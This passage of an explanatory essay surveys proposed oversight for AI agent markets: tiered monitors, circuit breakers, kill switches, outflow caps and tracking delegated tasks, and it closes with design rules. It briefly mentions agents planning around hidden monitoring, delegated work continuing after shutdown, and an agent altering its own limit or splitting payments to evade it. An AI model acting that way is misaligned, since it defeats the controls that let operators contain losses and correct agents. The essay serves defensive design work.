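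In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for markets where AI agents trade with one another. They treat the Flash Crash as a warning that a sudden collapse among agents could spread to the ordinary economy. Their design has three levels of oversight. Automated overseers enforce basic rules and flag odd behaviour, a second automated system can put temporary holds on accounts or transactions, and human experts decide the hardest cases. They also suggest giving agents a separate currency. A natural place for a cap would then be the point where agents exchange it for ordinary money.

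Their later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes circuit breakers in more detail. A breaker could react to price swings, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. It might first raise the cost of transactions or slow particular agents, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. Trading would resume once someone had worked out what went wrong. The paper also recommends hiding details of the monitoring from the agents so that they can't plan around it. Hiding them could work in a private marketplace but not in a public smart contract, whose limits anyone can read.

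Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has started. If an agent asks three others to make 40 payments and is then switched off, the other three may carry on. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track all the tasks that an agent has delegated. A simpler safeguard for payments is to make every delegated payment rely on the first agent's authorisation, so that the bank can cancel that authorisation and refuse all 40.

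*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Somebody has to choose a kill switch's triggers in advance, but an agent may act in situations that nobody foresaw. This is a strong argument against relying on a list of forbidden behaviours. It applies much less to a cap on outflows, which needs no description of the attack. For example, Resupply's borrowing cap held even though nobody had predicted the zero price.

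Human approval can't replace automatic limits in fast markets, because nobody can review a decision that must be made within a second, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out. This review finds that published AI trading systems lack controls already required for algorithmic trading. *Agentic Trading* (2026) finds that papers often mention kill switches and position limits but rarely describe them well enough for others to reproduce. It recommends placing these controls outside the language model.

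*Prediction Arena* (2026) shows that strict limits are practical in a small live test. Each agent traded with $10,000 in a separate account and could put no more than 15% of it into one market. It couldn't borrow or send money elsewhere, and software compared its records with the exchange's after every trading cycle. An agent could therefore lose $10,000 at most. These limits suit an experiment better than a company that has to pay thousands of suppliers, and the test reveals little about how large numbers of agents would affect one another. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, no study has measured how trouble spreads from compromised agents to the rest of a market. The paper suggests a simulation that varies the share of compromised agents, which would also be a good test of the proposed breakers.

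### Design rules that the evidence supports

Stock markets have used trading halts for decades, while the case for withdrawal caps rests on a few incidents and on arithmetic. Breakers for agent markets are still proposals. With those differences in mind, a firm or protocol can reasonably follow these rules:

1. **Start from the loss you can bear.** A firm that could survive losing $10 million and needs four hours to respond should allow at most $2 million per clock hour. If customers need more than that, it has to respond faster or hold more money in reserve.
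2. **Let software enforce the limit.** Knight's $2 million limit existed only on paper. An AI agent should not be able to change its own limit or get round it by splitting a payment.
3. **Map every exit, then test the stop button.** The test should include signing services, bridges and permissions that an attacker might have created, and staff should practise revoking them.
4. **Keep the power to pause separate from the power to move money.** A pause should expire unless a larger group renews it.
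5. **Leave safe actions open.** Borrowers should be able to repay loans and add collateral during a halt, and a bank should let urgent payments through after an extra check.
6. **Restart slowly.** Hydration planned to reopen in stages with lower limits while it watched for further trouble, according to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026). This is sensible because the first repair may be incomplete, as it was at the Indian firms that thieves robbed twice.
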